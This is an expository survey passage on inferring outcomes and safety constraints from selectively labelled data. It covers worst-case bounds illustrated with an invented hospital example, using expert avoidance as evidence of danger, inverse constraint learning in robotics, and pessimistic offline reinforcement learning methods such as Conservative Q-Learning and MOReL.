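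This step requires random assignment and also an exclusion restriction, which means that the clinician affects the risk of injury from the dose only by deciding who receives it. If lenient clinicians also test their patients' blood more often and catch problems early, their 27 injuries understate the harm the dose would do under other clinicians. Randomising the patients would not remove this difference.

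The analyst can learn more by assuming that lenient clinicians would dose everyone whom strict clinicians would dose. Then, of every 3,000 patients, all clinicians would dose 600, only lenient clinicians would dose 1,800, and nobody would dose the other 600. The 1,800 additional doses caused 24 additional injuries, so the injury rate among these marginal patients was 1.33%, compared with 0.5% among patients whom strict clinicians would dose.

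If the injury rate never falls as clinicians become more lenient, it is at least 1.33% among the 600 patients whom no clinician would dose. Dosing them would add at least eight injuries to the 27, which raises the lower bound to about 1.2%. The upper bound stays at 20.9%.

A single estimate requires an assumption about how the injury rate changes from the patients clinicians would dose most readily to those they would dose least readily. When all 3,000 patients are ranked in that order, the first fifth has an injury rate of 0.5%, and the next three-fifths average 1.33%. If the rate rises in a straight line along this ranking, the last fifth averages 2.17%. That adds 13 injuries, for a total of 40 among the 3,000 patients, or about 1.3%.

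| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Injury rate in the low-risk group |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% to 50.5% |
| Random assignment and the exclusion restriction | 0.9% to 20.9% |
| Lenient clinicians would dose everyone whom strict ones would, and the marginal rate never falls | 1.2% to 20.9% |
| The marginal rate rises in a straight line | 1.3% |

Even if the straight line is correct, the last estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 1.9%. If the line is wrong, the estimate could be far too low. For example, if the dose would injure 150 of the 600 patients whom lenient clinicians refused, perhaps because of an unrecorded allergy, the true injury rate is at least 5.9%. Unlike the straight line, the bounds in the second row allow for this possibility.

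The clinicians' identities also allow a test for hidden confounding. If clinicians had chosen among low-risk patients as if at random, strict and lenient clinicians would have the same injury rate among the patients they dosed, apart from chance. The actual rates are 0.5% and 1.1%. A gap this large could easily occur by chance with only 30 injuries, but the same rates in ten times as many patients would be strong evidence that clinicians used information outside the record.

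Splitting the record among too many clinicians can create false precision. Suppose 50 lenient clinicians treated 60 patients each and the same 27 injuries occurred. By chance, some clinician would almost certainly have at least two injuries, or 3.3% of that clinician's patients. Taking the highest lower bound across clinicians would then put the injury rate at 3.3% or more, although the lenient clinicians' combined record gives a lower bound of only 0.9%.

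### Learning from multiple decision-makers

Chen and colleagues generalise the second row of the table to any number of decision-makers. For each kind of person, they calculate worst-case bounds from every decision-maker's cases, then take the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. They prove that even unlimited data of this kind couldn't narrow the range further without another assumption.

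They also give a condition under which the record determines a single value. In the hospital, the formula divides the difference in recorded injuries per patient by the difference in doses per patient:

(0.9% − 0.1%) / (80% − 20%) = 1.33%.

The answer matches the straight-line estimate only because the strict and lenient clinicians' dosing rates, 20% and 80%, are equally far from 50%. The two estimates rest on different assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that any hidden characteristics that make a patient's treatment depend more on which clinician they see are unrelated to the patient's risk of injury.

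They describe three situations in which this holds. In the first, the record includes everything useful for predicting the outcome. In the second, the hidden factors that influence decisions are independent of those that affect outcomes. In the third, the decision-makers use hidden information in the same way, so that moving from a strict clinician to a lenient one adds the same number of percentage points to every similar patient's chance of the dose.

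In the hospital, the last of these would mean that each low-risk patient's chance of getting the dose is 60 percentage points higher with a lenient clinician than with a strict one. That chance could not be above 40% with a strict clinician or below 60% with a lenient one, so there could be no low-risk patient whom every clinician refuses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may often be implausible, and also develop a method that uses only the bounds.

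That method trains a classifier to predict outcomes while limiting its errors in the worst case. If u and l are the upper and lower bounds on the probability of default for a kind of applicant, it gives that kind a weight of

max(2u − 1, 0) + min(2l − 1, 0).

A positive weight favours predicting default, and a negative weight favours predicting repayment. Bounds of 30% to 90% give a weight of 0.4. Applicants whom everyone refused have bounds of 0% to 100%, which give a weight of zero, so they do not affect training. The classifier still makes predictions about them, based on what it learned from other applicants.

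Chen and colleagues tested both methods on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, randomly assigned the applications to them and hid the outcomes of the applications they refused. The officers' decisions depended partly on a hidden variable related to repayment. The new methods' advantage over training on accepted applicants alone grew as the hidden variable became more influential, especially for the method based on bounds.

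The bounds did better than the single-value formula even when the condition for a single value held. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the formula divides one estimated quantity by another, which can make the result unstable. Their test measured how many outcomes the classifiers predicted correctly, so it doesn't show how well the methods would estimate a harm rate. For an injury that affects 1% of patients, a classifier can be 99% accurate by predicting that nobody will be injured.

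### Algorithmic frontiers

Missing outcomes also make it harder to decide whether one algorithm should replace another. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study algorithms that make decisions about two groups of people. An algorithm is on the *fairness-accuracy frontier* if no alternative improves accuracy for either group, or fairness, without worsening another of the three. Regulators might want to know whether an algorithm already in use is on the frontier, but its error rates and those of the alternatives depend on outcomes nobody observed.

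Liu and colleagues first make no assumption about why outcomes are missing. They consider yes-or-no outcomes, measure accuracy by the share of wrong predictions, and measure fairness by the gap between the two groups' chances of receiving a particular decision. To test an existing algorithm, they fill in every missing outcome with the algorithm's own prediction. This favours the algorithm as much as possible, so a competitor that still does better will do better whatever the missing outcomes are.

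Leaving fairness aside, suppose the existing algorithm predicts default for 1,000 similar applicants and a competitor predicts repayment for all of them. The record has outcomes for 700, of whom 600 repaid and 100 defaulted. The worst case for the competitor is that the other 300 would all have defaulted. Even then, it is wrong about only 400 applicants and the existing algorithm is wrong about 600, so the competitor is more accurate whatever the missing outcomes are. If the record had outcomes for only 400 applicants, this argument could never succeed, because the existing algorithm might be right about the other 600.

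When an algorithm fails the test, Liu and colleagues can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They prove that no other algorithm can guarantee a larger improvement in accuracy for both groups without being less fair than the original.

They can identify the whole frontier exactly, for any measure of accuracy or fairness, under two stronger assumptions: that there is no hidden confounding, and that every kind of person's chance of having an observed outcome is above some positive minimum. They derive an estimator and confidence sets for this case. They have not yet published empirical results, and their software and applications are still in development.

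Liu and colleagues allow outcomes to be missing for any reason, but they still assume that every kind of person has a positive chance of appearing in the record with a good outcome and a positive chance of appearing with a bad one. This assumption fails for the hospital's high-risk patients.

### Patients whom every clinician refuses

Neither strict nor lenient clinicians gave any high-risk patients the dose, so even if each group saw 500 of them, both sets of records would leave the injury rate h anywhere between 0% and 100%. For these patients, the formula that gave 1.33% for low-risk patients becomes zero divided by zero, and there are no marginal patients from whom to extrapolate. Using 1.33% instead of 1% for the low-risk group would shift the possible harm rate of giving everyone the dose from 1.5%–11.5% to 1.7%–11.7%, a range still ten points wide.

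Heckman's model would produce an estimate for high-risk patients if the outcome equation assumed that damage rises in a straight line with the risk score. The correction for selection might improve the estimates for scores of 1 and 2, but the estimate for a score of 3 would come from extending the line. If the analyst instead gave high-risk patients their own term in the outcome equation, they could not estimate that term from the record. The correction would not help, because λ grows without limit as the chance of receiving the dose approaches zero.

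A leniency comparison therefore works best when decision-makers disagree. In a related argument about hiring, Cowgill (2020) notes in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that inconsistent recruiters sometimes interview people they would normally reject, which gives an algorithm evidence about those candidates. Cowgill's model predicts that an algorithm can remove the recruiters' biases only if their decisions are noisy enough, and will otherwise reproduce or worsen them. A hospital that trained all its clinicians to follow the same guideline might treat patients more safely, but it would lose the disagreements that narrowed the bounds for the low-risk group.

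Demonstrators can also stop taking an action for good reasons and never discover that they were wrong. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) analyses a decision-maker who accepts or rejects a series of similar applicants and sees outcomes only for those accepted. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the best policy is to accept applicants while their estimated success rate stays above a threshold. The threshold starts low, because early outcomes provide useful information, and rises as evidence accumulates. Once the estimate falls below it, the decision-maker rejects all later applicants and learns nothing more.

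An unlucky run of failures can therefore permanently stop the decision-maker from gathering evidence, even under the best possible policy. Wei finds that if only the long-run average reward matters, the best policy always gives applicants some chance of acceptance, because a few more failures don't affect that average. Those failures may be tolerable for small loans, but not in a hospital, where they can injure patients.

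## Avoidance as evidence of danger

None of the hospital's clinicians gave a high-risk patient the high dose. So far we have treated this only as a gap in the data, but the clinicians presumably had a reason. When experienced people all avoid an action, it is reasonable to suspect that the action is dangerous. Some researchers in machine learning and robotics have developed methods that use this inference to fill the gap.

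### Four premises

Inferring danger from avoidance requires assuming that the demonstrators could have taken the action, that it would have served their goal if it had been safe, that they knew how dangerous it was, and that they avoided it for that reason.

Legal rules can make the first premise false. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that in New Hampshire, people arrested for murder or for violating a domestic-violence protective order may be ineligible for release before trial. They suggest that in such cases, where every judge detains the defendant, an analyst could trust the judges' consistency. But a judge who has no choice isn't expressing an opinion about danger, so a hundred such detentions contain no more information about it than the rule does. Legislators may have written the rule because they were concerned about danger, or about how the public would react to a release.

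The second premise fails if the action is expensive or useless. For example, if the high dose does nothing for high-risk patients because their illness is too advanced, doctors would withhold it even if it had no side effects.

The third fails when demonstrators don't know how dangerous the action is. Doctors who have never given the dose to a high-risk patient have never seen it injure one, so their fear must come from somewhere else, such as pharmacology or one memorable case at another hospital. Clinicians who withhold contrast dye to protect the kidneys may be in this position. The same may be true of Wei's decision-maker, who stops accepting applicants after an unlucky run and never finds out that it was only bad luck.

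Avoidance is poor evidence of danger when it comes from habit or prejudice. Someone who has driven to work by the same road for twenty years hasn't judged the other roads to be dangerous. Shared prejudice is harder to detect than habit, because loan officers who all refuse applicants from one district may sincerely believe those applicants are bad risks.

Avoidance can still be evidence of danger when the premises are uncertain. Suppose a doctor would refuse a dangerous dose 95% of the time, and would refuse a harmless one 20% of the time out of habit, thrift or ignorance. A refusal then multiplies the odds that the dose is dangerous by 95/20, or 4.75. An analyst who started at 50% should move to 83%, and to 96% if a second doctor independently refused. But if both doctors were following the same guideline, the second refusal would add nothing. Doctors trained at the same school may also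 share habits, so a hundred refusals from them may be worth only a few independent ones.

### Unanimous refusals as labels

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using unanimous decisions to fill in missing outcomes. They first train a model to predict what the human experts will decide. If the predicted chance that the experts will make the decision that reveals the outcome is below a small threshold (5% in their tests), they assume the experts are right and enter the outcome the experts presumably expected. They leave the other missing outcomes blank, and can give extra weight to recorded cases that resemble the cases left blank.

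They tested this on records from a hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The data cover 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children between 2010 and 2014, with more than 800 variables for each referral. Call workers decide which cases to investigate. The outcome, known only for investigated cases, is whether the authorities removed the child from the home within two years. A decision not to investigate is a sign of safety here, because the worker presumably sees little risk. The method therefore assigns the label "no removal" to cases that workers would consistently decline to investigate.

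On the real data, these labels made little difference, and overall accuracy didn't change. A model trained only on investigated cases already gave low risk scores to the cases that workers would confidently turn down, and there were few such cases to relabel.

The effect was larger in a semi-synthetic version. The researchers kept the real decisions and outcomes for cases with more than a 90% predicted chance of investigation, and changed the rest so that the worker turned them down and no removal followed. A model trained only on the investigated cases performed poorly on the others, and the added labels lowered its risk scores for them. Testing the model on investigated cases alone would not have exposed the problem. Because the researchers made all the altered refusals correct, the experiment shows how much the method can gain when experts are right but does not measure how often they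 are right.

In the invented hospital, the method would treat each refusal as a sign of danger and label all 1,000 high-risk patients as injured. That sets their injury rate h to 100% and the harm rate of giving everyone the dose to 11.5%, the top of the worst-case range. A model trained on these labels would advise against the dose for such patients, which is sensible. But the labels are no basis for estimating harm, because the doctors might well refuse a dose that they expected to injure one patient in ten.

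### When all the experts share a bias

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) addresses a weakness in this approach. Only one worker handles each call, and different shifts get different kinds of calls, so a model might confidently predict refusal for some kind of call merely because one worker handled nearly all of them. The researchers therefore calculate how much each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. They treat a decision as consistent only if such changes barely affect the prediction, or if its support is spread over enough workers whose decisions mostly push it in the same direction.

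The researchers also let workers' consistent decisions replace recorded outcomes, because removal from the home is a narrow measure of risk. Many children in danger get help without leaving their families. The researchers used data from 46,544 calls and looked at the quarter of investigated cases that each model scored as riskiest. Adding the consistent decisions to the training data considerably increased the share of these cases in which a social worker confirmed the allegations or the family was offered services, while the share that ended in removal stayed about the same. The workers evidently recognised risks that a model trained only on removals missed. However, this comparison used only investigated cases, so it can't show whether the workers were right about the cases they consistently turned down.

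A simulation with known answers shows when the method fails. The researchers used emergency-room records and simulated 20 experts who decided which patients needed priority. They measured the probability that a model ranks a patient who needs priority above one who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Bias among the simulated experts | Model trained on outcomes | Model that also uses consistent decisions |
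|---|---|---|
| Half of them deny priority to all women | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All of them deny priority to 80% of the women who need it | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One of them sees 95% of the women and denies priority to all of those | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| All of them deny priority to all women | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method can handle prejudice as long as some experts don't share it or don't always act on it. If every expert always acts on it, their decisions look exactly like decisions based on shared knowledge, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that no data of this kind can distinguish the two cases.

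They suggest checking how much the added labels change the gap between a model's selection rates for men and women. The gap shifted by 59 percentage points in the last simulation and by 10 to 21 points in the others. A large shift is a reason to investigate, but a real difference in risk could also cause one. They also warn of self-fulfilling prophecies. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients they expect to die, the deaths will seem to confirm their judgement, and both the decisions and the recorded outcomes will be misleading.

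### Cheaper routes that nobody took

Roboticists have a more exact version of the argument, called *inverse constraint learning*, which infers from safe behaviour which states or actions the demonstrator treats as off limits. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turns the premises into mathematical assumptions. It assumes that the analyst knows how the demonstrator can move and what it is trying to minimise, such as the length of its route. It also assumes that the demonstrator minimises this quantity while staying out of some unsafe set, which the analyst doesn't know. Any route to the same goal with a lower value of this quantity must then enter the unsafe set, or the demonstrator would have taken it.

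Each demonstration therefore shows that every place on the chosen route is safe and that every more efficient route includes at least one unsafe place. If all but one of the places on a more efficient route are known to be safe, the remaining place must be unsafe. If two places are in doubt, at least one of them is unsafe, but the analyst can't tell which.

Chou and colleagues illustrate this with a 5-by-5 grid. The demonstrator can move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally, and takes the shortest path that avoids a U-shaped unsafe area. Each of the 25 cells could be safe or unsafe, so at first there are 2^25, or about 33.6 million, possible unsafe sets.

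| Number of demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible sets, given the cells crossed | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Possible sets, given the declined routes as well | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The first demonstration leaves 2^18 possible sets of unsafe cells, so it must have crossed seven of the 25 cells. After four demonstrations, 17 cells are certainly safe and eight are in doubt, which leaves 2^8, or 256, sets. The demonstrator also declined shorter routes, which reduces the sets to three. Six of the doubtful cells are unsafe in all three sets. Of the other two, the first, the second or both could be unsafe. More demonstrations would not help, because no shorter route passes through only one of those two cells.

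One of the three sets marks as unsafe every cell that the demonstrator never crossed. No number of demonstrations can rule this answer out, because a demonstration can prove that a crossed cell is safe or that a group of cells includes an unsafe one, but not that an uncrossed cell is safe.

### Why only the edge can be learned

Chou and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator can move at most a distance Δx in one time step, the only states that an analyst can prove unsafe from demonstrations like these lie within Δx of the edge of the unsafe set.

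A demonstrator's refusal to take a route shows only that the route is unsafe somewhere. To prove that a particular state is unsafe, an analyst has to know that every other state on the route is safe, including the ones immediately before and after it. Any state that can be proved unsafe this way is therefore at most one step from a safe one. Suppose a robot that moves up to half a metre per step always walks around a pond ten metres across. An analyst can use its detours to prove that the outer half-metre is unsafe, but can't rule out a safe island in the middle. As the time steps get shorter, the region that can be proved unsafe shrinks to the shoreline.

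Even this outer shell may be only partly learnable. A robot that minimises distance cannot shorten a straight path, so its walking along a long, straight wall reveals little about what is behind it. Analysts often also assume, for example, that neighbouring cells tend to be alike. This lets them infer what is in the middle of the pond, but the demonstrations no longer guarantee the result.

The argument also requires demonstrators who are good at minimizing their objective, such as distance. If a driver's route may be up to 10% longer than the shortest safe one, an 11-kilometre drive shows only that any route shorter than 10 kilometres is unsafe. A 10.5-kilometre route might be safe but not have occurred to the driver. When Chou and colleagues used people steering a simulated car, they treated routes with an objective value below 90% of the demonstrated route's as certainly unsafe. They gave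 the rest a probability of being unsafe that fell to zero as the values became equal. The errors were larger than in any of their other experiments.

A later paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020), computes all the constraints of a given form that fit the demonstrations, instead of choosing one. A state is guaranteed safe if it is safe under every such constraint, and guaranteed unsafe if it is unsafe under every one. The collection of these constraints is an identification region. In the grid, it contains three constraints, which make 17 cells guaranteed safe and six guaranteed unsafe, and leave two undecided.

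The guaranteed-safe states may be too few or too scattered to contain a path to the goal. The later method therefore starts from a prior, deletes every constraint that doesn't fit the demonstrations and lets the robot accept a small probability of entering an unsafe state. The deletions don't change the relative probabilities of the constraints that remain, so further demonstrations can't show which prior was right. An analyst who considered all possible sets of unsafe cells equally likely would conclude that each undecided cell in the grid has a 67% chance of being unsafe. One who initially gave each cell an independent 10% chance would conclude that the figure is 53%.

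### One task and ten tasks

Forbidding everything untried is a practical problem as well as a logical possibility. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that learns constraints by alternating between two steps. The first finds the most rewarding behaviour that the current constraint allows, and the second changes the constraint to penalise that behaviour as much as possible relative to the demonstrator's. If the learner explores widely and the demonstrator performed only one task, the second step tends to forbid every state that the demonstrator didn't visit.

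Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by using demonstrations of several tasks that share the same constraint. A person making toast and a person washing up have different reasons to move around a kitchen, but neither breaks the plates. A place that one task gives no reason to visit may be on the best route for another.

Researchers tested the idea in a maze with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot could pass through the walls but received a penalty for every step inside one, and the demonstrator avoided them. A constraint learned from a single task included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then combining the ten also failed. When the researchers trained one constraint on the demonstrations from all ten tasks, they approximately recovered the real walls, and the learner never had to touch them.

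The paper also gives conditions under which demonstrations determine the constraint completely, apart from its scale. The analyst needs as many distinct optimal demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action, or 200 in a 5 by 5 grid with eight moves. The constraint must have reduced the reward each of them could earn. Each demonstrator must also take every possible action in every state at least occasionally. (In the paper's geometric terms, their behaviour must not lie on the boundary of what is possible.) Demonstrators who never take some action fail this last condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to a no-overlap region.

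Kim and colleagues consider complete recovery too ambitious. They prove that a learner given enough randomly drawn tasks will be nearly as safe as the demonstrators, on average, over new tasks of the same kind. This guarantee is useful for a household robot, but a learner that meets it could still cause a disaster in a rare task.

In the hospital example, another task would correspond to another illness that the drug treats. If doctors gave high-risk patients the high dose for that illness, the record would contain the missing outcomes. If doctors withheld the high dose from these patients for five illnesses that it would help, it would be harder to believe that they simply considered it useless.

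### Treating everything untried as unsafe

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, deliberately forbid everything outside the range of the demonstrations. They describe each demonstrator by average totals, such as the minutes per trip a driver spends speeding and the minutes spent too close to the car in front. They assume that behavior is safe if certain weighted sums of these totals stay below unknown limits.

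If two drivers both stay within the limits, any mixture of their behaviour does too. Suppose one spends 2 minutes speeding and 8 minutes following too closely, and the other spends 6 and 4. Someone who drives like the first on half of all trips and like the second on the other half will average 4 minutes speeding and 6 following too closely, which must also be safe. Lindner and colleagues accept every such mixture and treat everything else as unsafe. They prove that no larger set can guarantee safety, because for any behaviour outside it, some possible limits fit all the demonstrations but rule that behaviour out.

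This method requires only that the demonstrators were safe. It works even if the analyst does not know what they wanted, and even if they did not take an action out of habit or because they had never heard of it. Because the method does not depend on why actions were left untried, it provides no evidence that those actions are harmful. It is closer to pessimism in offline reinforcement learning than to an argument from avoidance. Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to mixtures of old behaviour may do very badly at a new task.

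*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) tests the premise that the avoided behaviour would have been rewarding. The method draws boxes around the demonstrated behaviour and treats the regions outside them as forbidden. It then trains an agent to seek reward and counts how often the agent tries to enter each forbidden region. Rules that the agent hardly ever breaks are dropped, since the demonstrators presumably had no reason to enter those regions either. In a simple navigation example, this reduces six rules to one, which covers the real hazard.

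The pruned rules depend heavily on the task. In a simulation where a robot had to reach a goal, the average reward was 13.9 with rules learned from that task. It fell to 0.5 with rules learned from a task where the same robot pushed a box, because those rules were too strict. Using rules learned from the goal task for box pushing roughly doubled the safety violations. Pruning can also remove a true warning, because a region that is worthless to one agent may be tempting and dangerous to another.

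The argument about mixtures doesn't apply to Baert and colleagues' boxes, although they use it to justify them. The two boxes in their navigation example form an L, and a point halfway between the L's arms can lie outside both.

### Recent work on what demonstrations identify

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that even ideal demonstrations can't reveal exactly what the demonstrator was trying to avoid. A *backward reachable tube* is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, including the failures themselves. A car that can no longer avoid hitting a tree is in the tube before it touches the tree. A demonstrator who always avoids the tree must also avoid the tube, and the paper proves that the rules "never hit the tree" and "never enter the tube" have the same best policies. It also proves that, under idealised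 conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the tube.

The tube depends on what the demonstrator can do. Consider a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall that blocks the whole road. If its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second each second, it needs 25 metres to stop. A truck travelling at the same speed with brakes half as strong needs 50 metres. An analyst who learned the constraint from the car would consider the truck safe 30 metres from the wall, even though a crash would already be certain. Similarly, a treatment that looks safe at a hospital with an excellent intensive-care unit may be dangerous at a hospital without one.

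*Control barrier functions* help a controller steer away from such states in time. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the multi-task approach of Kim and colleagues to learn these functions from expert behaviour.

An analyst who can request more demonstrations can choose informative ones. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) selects new starting points and goals for which the demonstrator's route is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the constraint. The demonstrator stays cautious, so nobody has to take a dangerous action. An analyst working with logged data can't request new demonstrations.

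In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) extend the argument about better routes to robots whose mechanics the analyst doesn't know. They train a model on the demonstrations to predict how each action changes the robot's state. Then they slightly alter the actions in short stretches of the demonstrations and use the model to predict the results. If an altered version would have earned more reward, including the reward expected later, they treat it as an example of unsafe behaviour.

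They prove that such a version must break the constraint somewhere if the demonstrator was optimal and the predictions are correct, though they don't expect either condition to hold exactly. When the analyst already knows the form of the constraint and needs only a number, such as the position of a boundary, they use a different method that needs no altered versions. It looks for the number that makes the demonstrations closest to optimal under the learned model of the robot's mechanics. From a single demonstration, it estimated the boundary at −2.98 for one simulated robot, when the true value was −3. For another robot, whose demonstrations were further from optimal, it estimated the same boundary at −2.05 and so prohibited a strip that was safe.

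The researchers used four simulated mazes to test the method that alters demonstrations. The average overlap between the predicted and true unsafe areas, as a share of their combined area, was 0.71. An earlier method reached 0.43, even though it also had access to possibly unsafe behaviour. For this comparison, the researchers marked the 15% of each maze with the highest scores as unsafe, so the result shows how well the methods located the danger, not how well they estimated its extent.

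The researchers also used the learned constraints to train controllers for five more complex simulated robots. Violations fell by 35% to 97% compared with the earlier method, though one four-legged robot still spent an average of 15 out of every 1,000 time steps in violation, down from 82. This is strong evidence that declined opportunities contain usable information about danger. But the constraints in these simulations were real, and the demonstrators knew them and considered only those constraints and a reward that the researchers also knew. These conditions rarely all hold when the demonstrators are doctors or loan officers.

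### Forbidden actions and harmful ones

Even if all four premises hold, avoidance shows only that the demonstrators considered an action too dangerous. Suppose the invented doctors know the injury rates, expect the same benefit for every patient and give the high dose only when the risk is acceptable. They gave it to some medium-risk patients, so they must consider a 3% injury rate acceptable. They refused it to every high-risk patient, so h must be above 3%. Giving everyone the dose would then injure between 1.8% and 11.5% of patients, the same range that follows from monotonicity.

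Knowing more about the doctors' values could raise the lower limit. If the dose prevents a relapse in 8% of patients, and the doctors consider a relapse and the injury equally bad, they would refuse only when h was above 8%. The harm rate would then be at least 2.3%. But the upper limit would stay at 11.5%, because doctors who refuse a dose that injures 9% of patients would also refuse one that injures 90%. If the doctors overestimate the danger, the true harm rate could be below the lower limit.

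Treating a danger as a penalty that the demonstrator weighs against other considerations may not reveal how large the danger is. Chou and colleagues reject this approach because the analyst often can't tell whether a detour avoided a penalty or suited the task. Lindner and colleagues prove that when two demonstrators have different goals but the same safety limits, there may be no single penalty that explains the behavior of both. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the penalty a different weight in each task, but then its size can't be used as a measure of harm.

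When demonstrators accept a danger for a large enough benefit, they reveal an upper limit on how dangerous they think it is. If the doctors gave the high dose to a high-risk patient who would otherwise almost certainly die, they must have thought the dose offered a better chance of survival. But the record would then include that patient's outcome, so the high-risk group would no longer be a region without overlap.

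## How pessimism handles untaken actions

A doctor who refuses to give high-risk patients the high dose doesn't need to know whether it would injure 9% of them or 90%. An algorithm that only has to choose treatments can often do without that number too. Many offline reinforcement learning methods rely on this. Their pessimism keeps the estimated values of actions with little data low, so an action nobody took rarely looks best.

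### Why untried actions look good

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that choosing the action with the highest average recorded reward can fail badly, even when there are only two actions. For any record of 500 or more cases, they can construct an example in which the expected loss is close to 0.3, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1.

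Suppose one treatment earns a reward of 0.99 with every patient, and doctors have used it 499 times. Another earns 1 with half of patients and 0 with the rest, and doctors have used it once. Half the time, that one patient does well, so the second treatment has a perfect average and the algorithm switches everybody to it. The expected loss is about 0.25, and a million more records of the first treatment wouldn't reduce it.

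An action that nobody took has no average, so the algorithm has to get a number from somewhere else. In the invented hospital, where an injury counts as −1 and anything else as 0, a program that fills empty cells with zeros would rate the high dose as perfectly safe for high-risk patients. A neural network outputs a value for every action in every situation, and where it has no data, that value depends on how it happens to extrapolate from other cases.

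Sequences of decisions make the problem worse. *Q-learning*, a standard method, estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For each recorded step, it computes the target

r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. It then moves Q(s, a) towards this target. The maximum covers every action available in s′, whether or not anyone took it there.

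Suppose there are 25 possible actions, as in the sepsis records, and 15 of them never occur in some state. All 25 are truly worth 0, but the estimates for the untried ones contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 15 such errors averages about 1.7, so the algorithm values the state at about 1.7 and passes this excess back to every recorded action that leads there. If the estimates for untried actions one step earlier have similar errors around this inflated value, the excess grows to about 3.5. An agent that could act in the world would try the overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but an offline algorithm has no way to make that correction.

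Unlimited data of the same kind may not help either. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a review of the theory, describes a 1996 proof that the estimates of a closely related procedure can diverge even with infinite data and when the procedure can represent the correct value function.

### A penalty for thin data

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty from each average. The typical error of an average shrinks as one over the square root of the number of cases, so the penalty does too:

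pessimistic value = average recorded reward − c / √n,

where n counts how often the demonstrators took the action in that situation, and c sets the strength of the pessimism.

In the hospital, suppose again that the high dose prevents a relapse in 8% of patients, and that a relapse and an injury are equally bad. The net benefit of the dose is then 8 minus the number of injuries per 100 patients. With c set to 50, the values are:

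| Risk group | High doses recorded | Estimated net benefit | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,000 | 7 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| Medium | 300 | 5 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| High | 0 | no data, set to 0 | 50 | −50 |

Withholding the dose has a net benefit of zero by definition, and its penalty is at most 1.6, because the doctors withheld it from at least 1,000 patients in each group. The algorithm therefore gives the dose to low-risk and medium-risk patients and withholds it from high-risk ones. (With no cases, the formula would divide by zero, so Rashidinejad and colleagues treat an untried action as if its count were one and its average were zero.)

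The penalty accounts for chance variation but not for hidden confounding. If the 300 medium-risk patients got the dose because they looked sturdy, the injury rate for the whole group could be 8.4%, as in the earlier example. The true net benefit would be −0.4, but the algorithm would calculate a pessimistic value of 2.1 and approve the harmful treatment. More records would make this worse, because the penalty would shrink while the bias stayed the same.

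It is hard to choose c. The constant in Rashidinejad and colleagues' proof is so large that, for a hospital with three groups, two actions and 10,000 patients, the penalty after 3,000 doses would be about 2.8, when outcomes are scored from 0 to 1. The penalty would outweigh the outcomes, and the algorithm would copy what the doctors did most often with medium-risk and high-risk patients. With c near zero, the algorithm goes back to picking the action with the highest average. The researchers prove that, even for a single repeated choice, no single value of c is best both for records of nearly perfect demonstrators and for more mixed ones.

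### Lower values for unfamiliar actions

Counting works badly when every situation is slightly different, as with patients described by dozens of measurements. *Conservative Q-Learning*, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, has no counts. It trains a neural network to match the usual Q-learning targets while also minimising

α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)],

where the sum runs over all actions and α sets the strength of the pessimism. The first term in the brackets is close to the highest value of any action, so minimising it pushes down whichever actions look best at the moment. The second term pushes the recorded action back up.

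If two recorded actions have values of 0 and an untried one has a value of 3, the untried one receives 91% of the downward push. Recorded actions also have targets that hold their values near the observed rewards. An untried action has neither a target nor an upward push. In a table with a separate entry for each action, its value would therefore keep falling throughout training. In a neural network, all the values depend on the same weights, so the value of an untried action that resembles a good recorded one may not fall far.

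### A model with a worst-case exit

MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds pessimism into a learned model of the environment. It trains several neural networks on the logged data to predict what each action will lead to. If their predictions for an action in a given situation differ by more than a chosen threshold, MOReL treats that combination of situation and action as unknown. In the planning model, every unknown combination leads to a terminal state with a very low reward. An ordinary planning algorithm then searches for the best policy in this model and learns to avoid the unknown combinations.

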